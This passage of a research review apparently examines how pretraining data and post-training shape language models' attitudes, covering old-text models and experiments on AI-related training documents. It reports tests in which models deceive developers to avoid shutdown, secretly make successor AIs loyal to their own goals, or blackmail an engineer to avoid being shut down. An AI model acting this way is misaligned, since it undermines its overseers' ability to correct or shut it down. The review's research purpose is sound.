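Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, put moral questions to talkie but compared it with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's commercial assistant, not with the twin. They took 12 questions from old opinion polls, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. Each model completed the sentence with a one-word judgment and then a reason. They sampled 25 completions per sentence from each model and chose one to represent that model, usually from the side it took most often.

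The two models' chosen completions were on opposite sides for 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie's supported the death penalty and hitting children who misbehave, and described differences of race as "hostile to harmony in marriage".

It is hard to generalize from the figure of ten because the researchers wanted contested subjects. They began choosing the four General Social Survey items from a list ranked by how much public opinion had moved over the decades, which makes disagreement between an old and a new model likely. Talkie also took both sides on euthanasia and on hitting children often enough that the researchers classed its answers as two-sided, which a single chosen completion can't show.

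GPT-5.5's results depend heavily on the method. In 94 of 300 initial samples, it commented on the question without taking a position. The researchers then restricted it to two possible verdicts. This removed one real difference between the models, GPT-5.5's reluctance to take sides, which may come largely from post-training. It may also have made another difference look larger than it is.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of training data because GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size, ability and tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of talkie it used, describing it as untuned in one place and instruction-tuned in another. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the modern twin would allow a closer comparison, but they were studying whether talking to a model of the past changes how people see the past. Among 240 participants, those who talked to talkie became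 less inclined to think that people a century ago cared more about being good.

They also checked talkie against the oldest polls available. The side it took matched majority opinion on five of the eight Gallup items. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, after talkie's cutoff, and newspapers and books over-represent educated writers, so a perfect match was unlikely. Five out of eight is also close to chance. The result gives little support to the idea that a base model's stance follows public opinion at the time, though its stance could still follow the printed record.

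Evidence from Polish has the same gap. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Given a passage in the old spelling, these models kept to it, while modern Polish models did so only in part. The historical models also reproduced prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. Both findings fit the corpus view. But the modern models differed from the historical ones in more than their training text, so the comparison can't show how much more often the old text leads to such statements.

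### How modern tuning leaks into old-text models

A further problem is that modern models usually help tune an old-text model into an assistant. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by first fine-tuning talkie on questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Such text is heavily educational and polite, so the tuned model's manners may come more from sources like an 1859 etiquette guide than from the corpus as a whole.

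In the next stage, talkie wrote answers to a range of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well the answers followed the instructions, and preference optimization made the better-rated answers more probable. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The final stage fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

The judge's task was to rate obedience, but other preferences can affect its ratings. Suppose two answers about married women's work follow the instructions equally well, and the judge picks the more modern one 55% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, that small preference would steadily push the model toward present-day attitudes. The smaller talkie came out of this stage writing in numbered lists, like a modern web article, which is easy to see. A change in moral attitudes would be much harder to notice, because nobody has a record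 of what the model should have said. Levine and colleagues accept that the judge inevitably shapes talkie's behavior in anachronistic ways, and hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues tested old-text models for leaked facts, but not attitudes, by asking them about historical events. Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.3% of 1,025 events from after 1930 before tuning and 0.9% after, a rise from about three events to nine. With the same tuning, its success on events from before the cutoff rose from 8.8% to 53.3%. Most of the small increase on later events could therefore come from talkie getting better at answering questions, not from new facts leaking in.

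Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them from books in Harvard's library. To tune it, they restricted the vocabulary of the example answers. Each answer $y$ comes from a historical passage $p$, and a program accepts it only if

$$\text{words}(y)\subseteq V(p)\cup A,$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". The program allows for different word endings and for scanning errors. An answer based on an 1880 sermon can't mention "gender roles" or "mental health" unless the preacher did.

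They made 1,000 examples this way, with questions written by Claude Opus and checked by people. They then trained TypewriterLM's base model to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 examples after a language model filtered out incoherent ones. In both sets the answers are based on old text, and modern models influence only the questions and the selection of examples. The tuned models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, an old-text model trained on answers that modern assistants wrote freely.

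The rule controls vocabulary better than opinion. If a passage argues that women ought not to vote, an answer that leaves out "not" passes the check but says the opposite. The selection step could also favor passages whose views a modern judge finds agreeable, even if every word in them is old. Luo and colleagues did not test for either problem. They note that later social values are hard to detect because someone has to draw out specific answers and judge them.

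Modern text in the pretraining data can also weaken a model's old attitudes before tuning. One of TypewriterLM's leaks concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced it to a periodical that began before 1913 and kept publishing, but that the library had cataloged under its first year. A few such volumes could affect the model's answers about race more than their size suggests, because they may contain the corpus's only modern arguments on the subject.

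## Whether effects of pretraining data survive post-training

Most people use assistants, not base models, so a change in the data mixture matters to them only if some of its effect survives post-training. To measure this, researchers have to pretrain several models on different text, give them all the same post-training, and test them before and after. The few who have done this studied how models act in the role of an AI system, or how toxic their writing is. Nobody seems to have tested hedging or political stance this way.

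### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues suspected that descriptions of AI in training text are partly self-fulfilling. If the text contains many descriptions of scheming AIs, a model that is told it is an AI may predict scheming as its own next action. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on DCLM text, then midtrained each on 50 billion tokens.

The four models differ in what their training text contains about AI. One trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed the 9.3% of pretraining text that a word list flagged and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The list flagged documents that named AI companies or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and documents that mentioned both a robot and a word like "kills". The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% machine-written documents (5 billion tokens in pretraining and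 500 million in midtraining). In one model's documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down, and in the other's it takes the aligned action. The documents imitate news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The added documents, about 2,800 per question in each set, cover only the article questions, so the textbook questions serve as a held-out test. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

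| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and its effect carried over to the held-out questions. Adding misaligned documents raised the misalignment rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones.

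As in the opinion surveys, guessing pulls a score toward 50%, so a score of 45% doesn't establish a bad disposition. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one answer position, which suggests that it guessed more often. However, after post-training, the unfiltered and filtered models did equally well on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, which makes a large difference in test-taking skill less likely.

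Guessing would select the misaligned action on about half the questions, so it can't explain the aligned model's 9%. It also can't explain the results of two other base models whose training included misaligned documents only in its late stages. They chose the misaligned action on 67% and 74% of the article questions.

### The same models after identical post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed most of Olmo 3's recipe. It consisted of two passes over 2.15 million example conversations, then preference optimization on about 270,000 pairs of answers. It didn't include reinforcement learning.

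The results depend on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Every question to the base models followed a line such as "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", so the closest match after post-training is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". The table gives the results for the article questions. "HHH" marks a system prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

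| Training text | Base model, told it is an AI | Assistant, told it is an AI | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI-related text removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Aligned documents added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents was 35.5 points before post-training. With the matching prompt, it was 28.6 points afterward, so about four fifths of it survived. On the held-out questions, the gap fell from 33.7 points to 29.2.

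With matching prompts, though, post-training barely changed the unfiltered model. Its rate fell by less than 4 points on the article questions and by less than 1 on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in Olmo 3's recipe mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than what an AI should do when it could deceive its developers. The experiment therefore shows that a disposition can persist through post-training that hardly addresses it, as the persona account predicts.

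Ai2's own 7-billion-parameter assistants, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, chose the misaligned action on 13.0% and 13.6% of the article questions when told they were AI assistants. Those rates are about as low as the 12.4% for the model trained with aligned documents, though Ai2 had added no such documents. A developer can evidently reach a similar rate without them, but it isn't clear what lowered the rates of Ai2's assistants, which were trained on far more text and also went through reinforcement learning.

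### How misaligned documents led to a better assistant

The model trained with misaligned documents was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterward it did better than the unfiltered model under every prompt. On the held-out questions with the matching prompt, it chose the misaligned action 19.1% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered model.

Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier research on toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter versions of Olmo on the C4 web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step. The models then continued prompts about demographic groups, and an automatic rater scored the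 toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

Making 4chan 10% of the pretraining text raised the base model's toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5. After preference optimization the order reversed: the model with no 4chan text scored 38.9 and the 10% model scored 27.5. On another set of prompts, they scored 29.7 and 13.0 respectively. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced only a small difference, 39.3 versus 37.6, so the reversal depended heavily on the tuning method. After preference optimization, toxicity was higher with 20% 4chan text than with 10% or 15%.

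Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents toxicity internally. If a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. If $E_i$ is 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept, which may be something useful. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. Their hypothesis is that a model with more toxic training text separates toxicity more cleanly from other concepts, so tuning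 can suppress it with less damage. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers did detect toxic text from internal activity more accurately after training with 4chan posts, but the average improvement was small.

Of the experiments that follow a model through post-training, this one is closest to an ordinary mixture decision, because it changes the share of data from a forum and measures something close to tone. The mixture that made the base model sound worse also made it sound better after post-training, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to choose a mixture by looking at the base model.

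The same explanation fits some of the results on misaligned AI well. With matching prompts, post-training lowered the misaligned rate by 24 points in the model trained with misaligned documents and by 4 points in the unfiltered model. In the toxicity experiment, preference optimization lowered the score by 22 points in the model trained with 10% 4chan text and by 2.5 points in the model trained without it. The two experiments use different scales, but in both, the model trained on more examples of bad behavior changed far more.

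Tice and colleagues trained two models that saw misaligned documents only late in training, adding 500 million tokens of them to one model during midtraining and to the other in a short extra stage afterward. Under the matching prompt, post-training lowered these models' rates from 67% to 47% and from 74% to 48%, which left both worse than the unfiltered model. But these drops of 20 and 26 points were about as large as the drop for the model that had seen such documents throughout. All three were therefore easy to correct, and their final rates differed largely because their starting rates did.

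It is unclear why the model with misaligned documents throughout started so low. Its misalignment rate dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although midtraining contained the same proportion of misaligned documents as pretraining. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain the drop. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, so the model may just have been learning how to take the test. The documents may also have contributed. They describe both the aligned and the misaligned action and explain why the AI avoided the one it didn't take, which teaches a model to tell the two apart. A model that can do this may need only a little tuning to switch from choosing one to choosing the other.

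Chance could also explain the result. The researchers trained one model per mixture, and the unfiltered one came from an earlier project. The standard errors of 1 or 2 points reflect variation between prompt formats, not between training runs.

### Early and late documents

Adding the aligned documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The assistant kept between about half and four fifths of the improvement, depending on the system prompt, when the documents were added only in midtraining, and more than nine tenths when they were added in the extra stage after midtraining. Developers could therefore try this method on an existing base model without paying to pretrain it again.

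The timing of the aligned documents made a larger difference before post-training. When they made up half of the text in the extra stage, the base model's misaligned rate fell to 0.9%. After post-training, the rate was 14.4% with the matching prompt, slightly worse than for the model that had seen aligned documents throughout. This is another reason for caution about the experiments that train a finished model on partisan news or state media, because post-training may remove much of the effect of text added late.

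These runs don't isolate timing, because the models that saw the documents throughout training also saw about 11 times as many of them. A small amount of text late in training was nearly as effective as a large amount spread throughout, but it is unclear how well the same small amount would have worked only at the beginning.

### Limits of the test

For each article question in the test, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, so the tested model had in effect practiced those questions with the answers. The held-out questions are a better test, but the same model wrote them for the same purpose, on the same subject and in the same style.

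That style could itself be a clue. In many of the published examples, the misaligned option ends with a justification ("since my developers can't see this reasoning anyway") and the aligned option with a concession ("even though this might reveal..."). If the machine-written documents follow a similar pattern, a model could learn to prefer the sentence with the concession without learning anything about deception. Brazilek and Dunn suggest balancing sentence structure between the two sides of their animal welfare questions. Doing the same here would show how much the wording affects the results.

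Tice and colleagues checked in two ways whether the questions measure something about misalignment. First, they tested GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with the HHH prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore tell the options apart, but it might do so from how they are worded. Second, they fine-tuned their own models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly. These models then chose the misaligned action substantially more often, which is harder to explain by wording alone.

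The subject is also narrow. Whether an AI should resist being shut down has little to do with abortion, taxes or how politely a model writes, and most people would consider one answer plainly wrong. The training text contains many arguments on both sides of political questions, so the same proportion of new documents might have much less effect on how a model answers them.

The personality results suggest that the effect is narrow. On the TRAIT questionnaire, the base model trained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but the models hardly differed on the Big Five traits. Post-training removed most of the differences. The 5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems changed the model's answers about AI behavior but had little lasting effect on its answers about personality.

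For models trained on filtered text, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the AI is a cheerful companion. This did not work well either, and was much less effective than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest this may be because most of a novel's text is about other characters and scenery, or because their models were too small to apply lessons from the stories to a decision about deceiving developers.

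Adding aligned documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks after post-training from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the documents were added late. The largest drops were on easy science questions (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%). The content of the documents probably didn't cause the drop, because misaligned documents lowered the average almost as much. Adding aligned documents to the filtered text instead left the physical reasoning score at 66% but lowered the arithmetic score from 35% to 24%. Such uneven changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

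### Further training on unrelated tasks

Ji and colleagues' elasticity argument implies that an assistant could drift back toward its base model with further training. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained their assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The assistants' misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels.

For most of the models this is a weak test, because post-training had barely changed them and there was little to reverse. The model trained on misaligned documents is more informative, because its score fell by 24 points during post-training and did not rise again. However, Ji and colleagues observed the rebound when they trained models against their alignment, which programming exercises don't do.

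Training that opposed the effects of pretraining overwhelmed them. After fine-tuning on the bad advice, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers, and the one pretrained with aligned documents did not consistently do better than the others.

### Reflections in the assistant's voice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added a different kind of text and controlled the timing more carefully. The researchers used a classifier to find the harmful documents in Dolma 3, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and randomly chose an equal amount of harmless text. They inserted a short reflection into each of these documents, which were about 10% of the total. A language model wrote the reflections using a list of 35 moral principles, called a constitution. Each reflection comments in the first person on the text so far and cites the principles that apply.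 It follows the marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Reflections average 53 tokens, so they add about 0.55% to the training text.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, they trained one model without reflections, one with reflections throughout pretraining, and one with the same reflections only in midtraining. They also trained versions with reflections in both stages and versions without the harmful documents. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

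The tests cover more than the conduct of AI systems. One has four-option questions about the constitution. Another uses dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the fine-tuning targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and can report this or keep quiet so that patients still get the drug. The researchers use such choices to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and care, and to count how often a model takes the risky option. They also measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers.

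At the larger size, the model's values depended on when reflections appeared in training. The model with reflections throughout chose risky options 19 points less often than the one with reflections only in midtraining, and 18 points less often than the one with none. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other two ranked learning and creativity highest. This is the best evidence so far that changing pretraining text can alter a finished assistant's moral priorities.

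At the smaller size, the advantage over midtraining was only about 4 points, and all the models ranked values similarly. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with scale. That may be right, but they tested only two sizes, with one run of each model, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text.

Reflections in midtraining alone helped models resist jailbreaks as well as reflections throughout, or slightly better. Text seen early in training may therefore matter more for what a model favors, and text seen late for whether it refuses. When the researchers disabled the internal direction that controls refusal, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, but the models with early reflections kept their lead on values.

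The early and late versions also differ in what the model learned to predict. In pretraining, it learned to predict the document and the reflection together, while in midtraining it saw the document again but learned only from the reflection. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, the researchers kept reflections throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents. Its score on the constitution fell nearly to that of a model trained without reflections. So late reflections may have had less effect partly because the model had learned the documents separately from the reflections.

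In the same experiments, models trained on third-person reflections also scored close to models trained on no reflections on the constitution test, although they were slightly harder to jailbreak. The assistant seems to have adopted the values in a short comment only when the comment was written in the first person. Brazilek and Dunn found no significant effect from switching between first and third person, but their passages described animals, and nothing in them connected the "I" with the assistant.

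### Post-training that matches the pretraining text

The early reflections improved the model's choices in the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning data resembled the reflections. In the standard setup, the same model wrote both the reflections and the fine-tuning answers, using the same constitution and a similar style. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same questions instead, the advantage on risky choices disappeared. They call the necessary link "persona binding", meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character in the pretraining data.

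The models without reflections had the same fine-tuning on the constitution and gained less, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle. The model without reflections then never cited that principle, but the model with early reflections still did so at 21% of the usual rate on average, so it must have learned to cite it in pretraining.

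A developer who upweights encyclopedias or forums in an ordinary mixture doesn't usually write fine-tuning data in the same voice. If binding depends on that match, as Minder and colleagues describe, the values in such text could be present in the base model and still have little influence on the assistant. The documents about AI systems did influence an assistant without matching fine-tuning data, but they covered the same situations as the test.

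Minder and colleagues' further claim that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining is too strong. They fine-tuned on only 300,000 short conversations, and in other experiments, such as Dierking and colleagues' training on cultural values, fine-tuning reversed a model's preferences on nearly all new questions.

### Documents and stories in Claude's training

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often Claude resorts to blackmail in a test where it learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. They trained a base model further on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. With a large, well-constructed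 set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The stories weren't about blackmail, so the improvement can't come from training on the test scenario, as it might in the experiment with documents written from the questions. As few as 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misaligned behavior. The rewritten novels failed, but Claude is a far larger model, which may help it apply a story's lesson elsewhere. Anthropic's stories also describe the AI's reasons and inner deliberation in detail, whereas the AI in the novels was often a minor character.

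Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude falls back on expectations from pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have had one set of expectations for Claude and another for AI characters in general, and post-training mainly improved the first.

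Their other results show that post-training also has a large effect. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced misaligned behavior about as much as fine-tuning on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader audit. A small amount of post-training can therefore change behavior well beyond its examples if it teaches reasons and not just the correct action.

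Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects persist through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues did not test. They trained four versions of a smaller Claude model on tasks that reward harmless behavior. The versions that had already trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. But the rewards and the documents encouraged similar behavior, so the result doesn't show how much would survive training that rewards something else, such as finishing a task by any means.

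## Why the two causes are rarely separated, and an experiment that would separate them

To separate the effect of the data mixture from that of post-training, researchers have to vary both. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same, while Bhatia and colleagues kept the base models the same and changed the tuning data. Minder and colleagues changed both to some extent, but they trained each model only once, and the reflections they added are nothing like an ordinary data source. Nobody seems to have varied both and measured the effect on hedging or political stance.

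### What developers test

The obvious obstacle is compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or more than three months on a machine with eight GPUs. They say they trained only one model per mixture because their resources were limited.

But developers train small models on competing mixtures all the time, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one company does this. Before training Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, Reflection tested each proposed change to the data on a series of smaller models. For each model it calculated

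$$\text{compute efficiency}=\frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C},$$

where $C$ is the computation used to train on the changed data, $L$ is the resulting loss on held-out text, and $C_{\text{old}}(L)$ is the computation that the old data would need to reach the same loss. If the old data would need 20% more computation, the figure is 1.2. Reflection accepted a change if it reliably raised compute efficiency across model sizes without making training less stable or lowering scores on other evaluations.

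These criteria don't include tone, hedging or stance, so a mixture that made the model hedge twice as often could meet them without anyone noticing the change. Checking for such changes would take little extra work, because the small models already exist and only need to be sampled.

### Comparing released models

Researchers can avoid training by comparing released models, but these differ in much more than their data. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on DCLM-Baseline with Llama, Mistral and other base models. The DCLM-Baseline model produced toxic text about as often as the others and showed similar social biases, but it was worse at recognizing toxic comments. They concluded that DCLM-Baseline contains about as much bias and toxicity as the other models' training data.

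That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The models also differ in design and length of training, and two differences that have opposite effects can produce similar scores. The problem is worse with finished assistants, because each developer also uses its own post-training.

### Post-trained models in the pretraining data

Even a well-controlled comparison of base models wouldn't completely isolate pretraining from post-training, because assistants now help to produce the pretraining data.

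Language models help select pretraining data, as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu. Reflection had a language model rate the quality of several hundred thousand web documents and trained a classifier on the ratings. It used the classifier's scores to decide which 45% of the English web text to keep and how often to repeat it. If the language model rates calm, balanced prose slightly higher, that bias affects trillions of tokens. Reflection tested the model on a small set of hand-picked documents that included well-written pages on taboo subjects, presumably to check that it was rating the writing and not the subject.

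Assistants also write some of the data. For Beam's midtraining, open models rewrote technical passages as tutorials and discussions, solved problems and checked the results. Reflection used many models so that no single model's habits would dominate. This should dilute quirks unique to one model, but habits that most assistants share, such as a polite and even-handed tone, would remain.

Finally, people post chatbot output online, and web crawls collect it. DCLM's raw pages all predate 2023, so they should contain little of it. But the DCLM filter learned which pages to keep partly from machine-written answers.

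A recent base model may therefore sound like an assistant because of how earlier models were post-trained. Researchers could measure this influence by filtering the same set of pre-2023 pages separately with a classifier trained on people's ratings and one trained on a model's ratings, then training base models on each filtered set.

### Two mixtures and two recipes

The simplest experiment that separates the two causes is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors it varies. It needs two data mixtures, A and B, and two post-training recipes, 1 and 2. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) defines a recipe as the training algorithm, the data, the developer's choices in selecting that data, and any output format the recipe teaches. Two recipes can differ in all of these at once, so the design would measure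 their combined effect.

Researchers would pretrain several models on each mixture with different random seeds, test them, and then give a copy of every model each recipe and test again. Let $Y_{A0}$ be the average score of mixture A's base models, and $Y_{A1}$ and $Y_{A2}$ the averages after each recipe. The mixture effect before tuning is

$$M_0=Y_{B0}-Y_{A0}.$$

After tuning there is one mixture effect for each recipe, and their average summarizes them:

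$$M_1=Y_{B1}-Y_{A1},\qquad M_2=Y_{B2}-Y_{A2},\qquad M=\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}.$$

The interaction is $M_2-M_1$. It measures how much the effect of the mixture depends on the recipe.

In this invented example, the score is the percentage of questions on which a model favors a larger welfare state. Recipe 1 contains no political examples, and recipe 2 contains many balanced ones.

| | Before tuning | After recipe 1 | After recipe 2 |
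|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture A | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Mixture B | 62% | 68% | 52% |
| Mixture effect | 8 points | 8 points | 2 points |

The average effect after tuning is 5 points, and the interaction is −6. The mixture's full effect remains after tuning with a recipe that ignores politics, but only a quarter of it remains after tuning with one that addresses politics. An experiment with only one of these recipes would have supported the corpus view or the post-training view, depending on the recipe used.

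The same numbers show why released assistants are so hard to interpret. Suppose one company releases a model with mixture A and recipe 1, and another releases one with mixture B and recipe 2. If $R$ is the average effect of switching from recipe 1 to recipe 2, the difference between the two models is

$$Y_{B2}-Y_{A1}=M+R.$$

Here $M$ is 5 and $R$ is −13, so the second company's model scores 8 points lower. Someone who attributed the difference to the data would wrongly conclude that mixture B makes models less favorable to the welfare state, when it makes them more favorable under both recipes.

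Leaving out combinations can also mislead in less extreme cases. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and optimizer of small language models in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. One change, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the prediction loss by 0.019 on its own but had almost no effect on average across the 16 combinations.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment with this layout in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on both their own and each other's instruction data, using three fine-tuning seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. The models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data.

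This is good evidence that something fixed before fine-tuning matters, but it may not be the data. The two base models also differ in size and design, and each was pretrained only once. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora and rejected it as "costly and unrealistic".

### Defining and controlling the mixture change

The weights in a data mixture sum to 1, so researchers who add encyclopedic text have to specify what it replaces. Suppose encyclopedic text rises from 5% to 20% of the mixture, and forums start at 15%. If every other source shrinks in proportion, forums fall to 12.6%. If only forums shrink, they fall to zero. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fits a statistical model to the results of many small training runs. Because the weights must sum to 1, it doesn't treat a source's coefficient as the effect of adding that source with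 everything else unchanged.

The effect of adding one kind of text also depends on how much of it the mixture already contains. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of the pretraining text fixed, varied the rest, and fine-tuned every model in the same way. When the varied part was all instruction-style code, the models solved 19.5% of a set of programming problems within 20 attempts. Replacing a quarter of that code with artificial reasoning tasks raised the figure to 22.6%, but replacing all of it lowered the figure to 15.9%. Encyclopedic text might likewise reduce hedging at one share of the mixture and have no effect on it, or increase it, at another.

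For a fair test, both mixtures should also have the same total number of tokens and, where possible, the same number of passes over each source. They should cover the same topics in the same proportions. Researchers could arrange this by sorting pages with a tool like WebOrganizer and then changing only their format. Neither mixture should include assistant-style text in midtraining, or the "before tuning" scores will already reflect some tuning.

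The forced-choice answers in the tests should also share nearly all their vocabulary and have similar sentence structures, as Brazilek and Dunn recommend. To test hedging and tone, researchers should have every model continue the same openings, some that set a register and some that don't, so that they can tell a shift in the default register from a shift within a register.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

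Another invented example shows how many training runs this takes. Researchers pretrain three models on each mixture and give each model 1,000 forced-choice items. Scores for models trained on the same mixture have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points because of the random seed. With answers near 50%, using only 1,000 items adds a standard error of 1.58 points to each model's score. The standard error of the difference between the mixtures is then

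$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\left(3^2+1.58^2\right)}\approx 2.77\text{ points}.$$

Six models leave four degrees of freedom for estimating the variation. The 95% interval therefore extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 7.7 points, each way, and the experiment would usually fail to detect a 5-point effect.

More items would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ±6.8 points. With nine models per mixture, the experiment would detect a 5-point effect about four times in five, but those 18 runs would take 360,000 GPU-hours at the size Tice and colleagues used. The problem is also easy to overlook, because pooling the 3,000 answers for each mixture and ignoring the seeds would give an interval of ±2.5 points and make the 5-point difference look clearly significant.

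The second recipe adds much less to the cost, because both recipes start from the same pretrained models. Sharing those models also makes the interaction easier to measure than the mixture effect. If one pretraining run happens to produce a left-leaning model, that model will probably lean left after both recipes, so the chance difference mostly cancels when researchers compare the recipes.

The 3-point spread is only a guess, and researchers should measure it before choosing the number of runs. Sengupta first estimated the noise in the small-model experiment from single runs, using a standard statistical shortcut, and got about six times the figure from repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five model sizes. It found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions, but stable benchmark scores don't guarantee a stable stance. Researchers could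 estimate the spread in dispositions directly, without training new models, by giving a moral or political test to the ten runs at one size.

### Many changes in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute needed by testing ten separate changes in one training run. They retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, and nearly all the changes were to the training text. Together the changes affected 1.8% of the tokens, and the model did almost as well as the original on unrelated benchmark questions (55.2% versus 55.5%).

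Several of the experiments measured how the effect grows with the amount of data. Benchmark questions and answers that appeared four times in the training text inflated the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, while those that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19 points. For rare strings planted in the text, going from one appearance to 16 only doubled a measure of how much the model reveals about its training data. Replacing 0.09% of the text with mathematical reasoning problems significantly improved the model's performance on such problems. These results differ so much that a source's share of the mixture gives little idea of how large its effect will be.

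The method works only if the changes don't interfere. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's notation, the experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}}\overset{d}{=}Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of other experiments. That is, the outcome of an experiment has the same distribution whichever others share the run. To check this in advance, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly with about 1% of the text replaced by the material for one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference among their ten experiments. Benchmarks did interfere: training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points.

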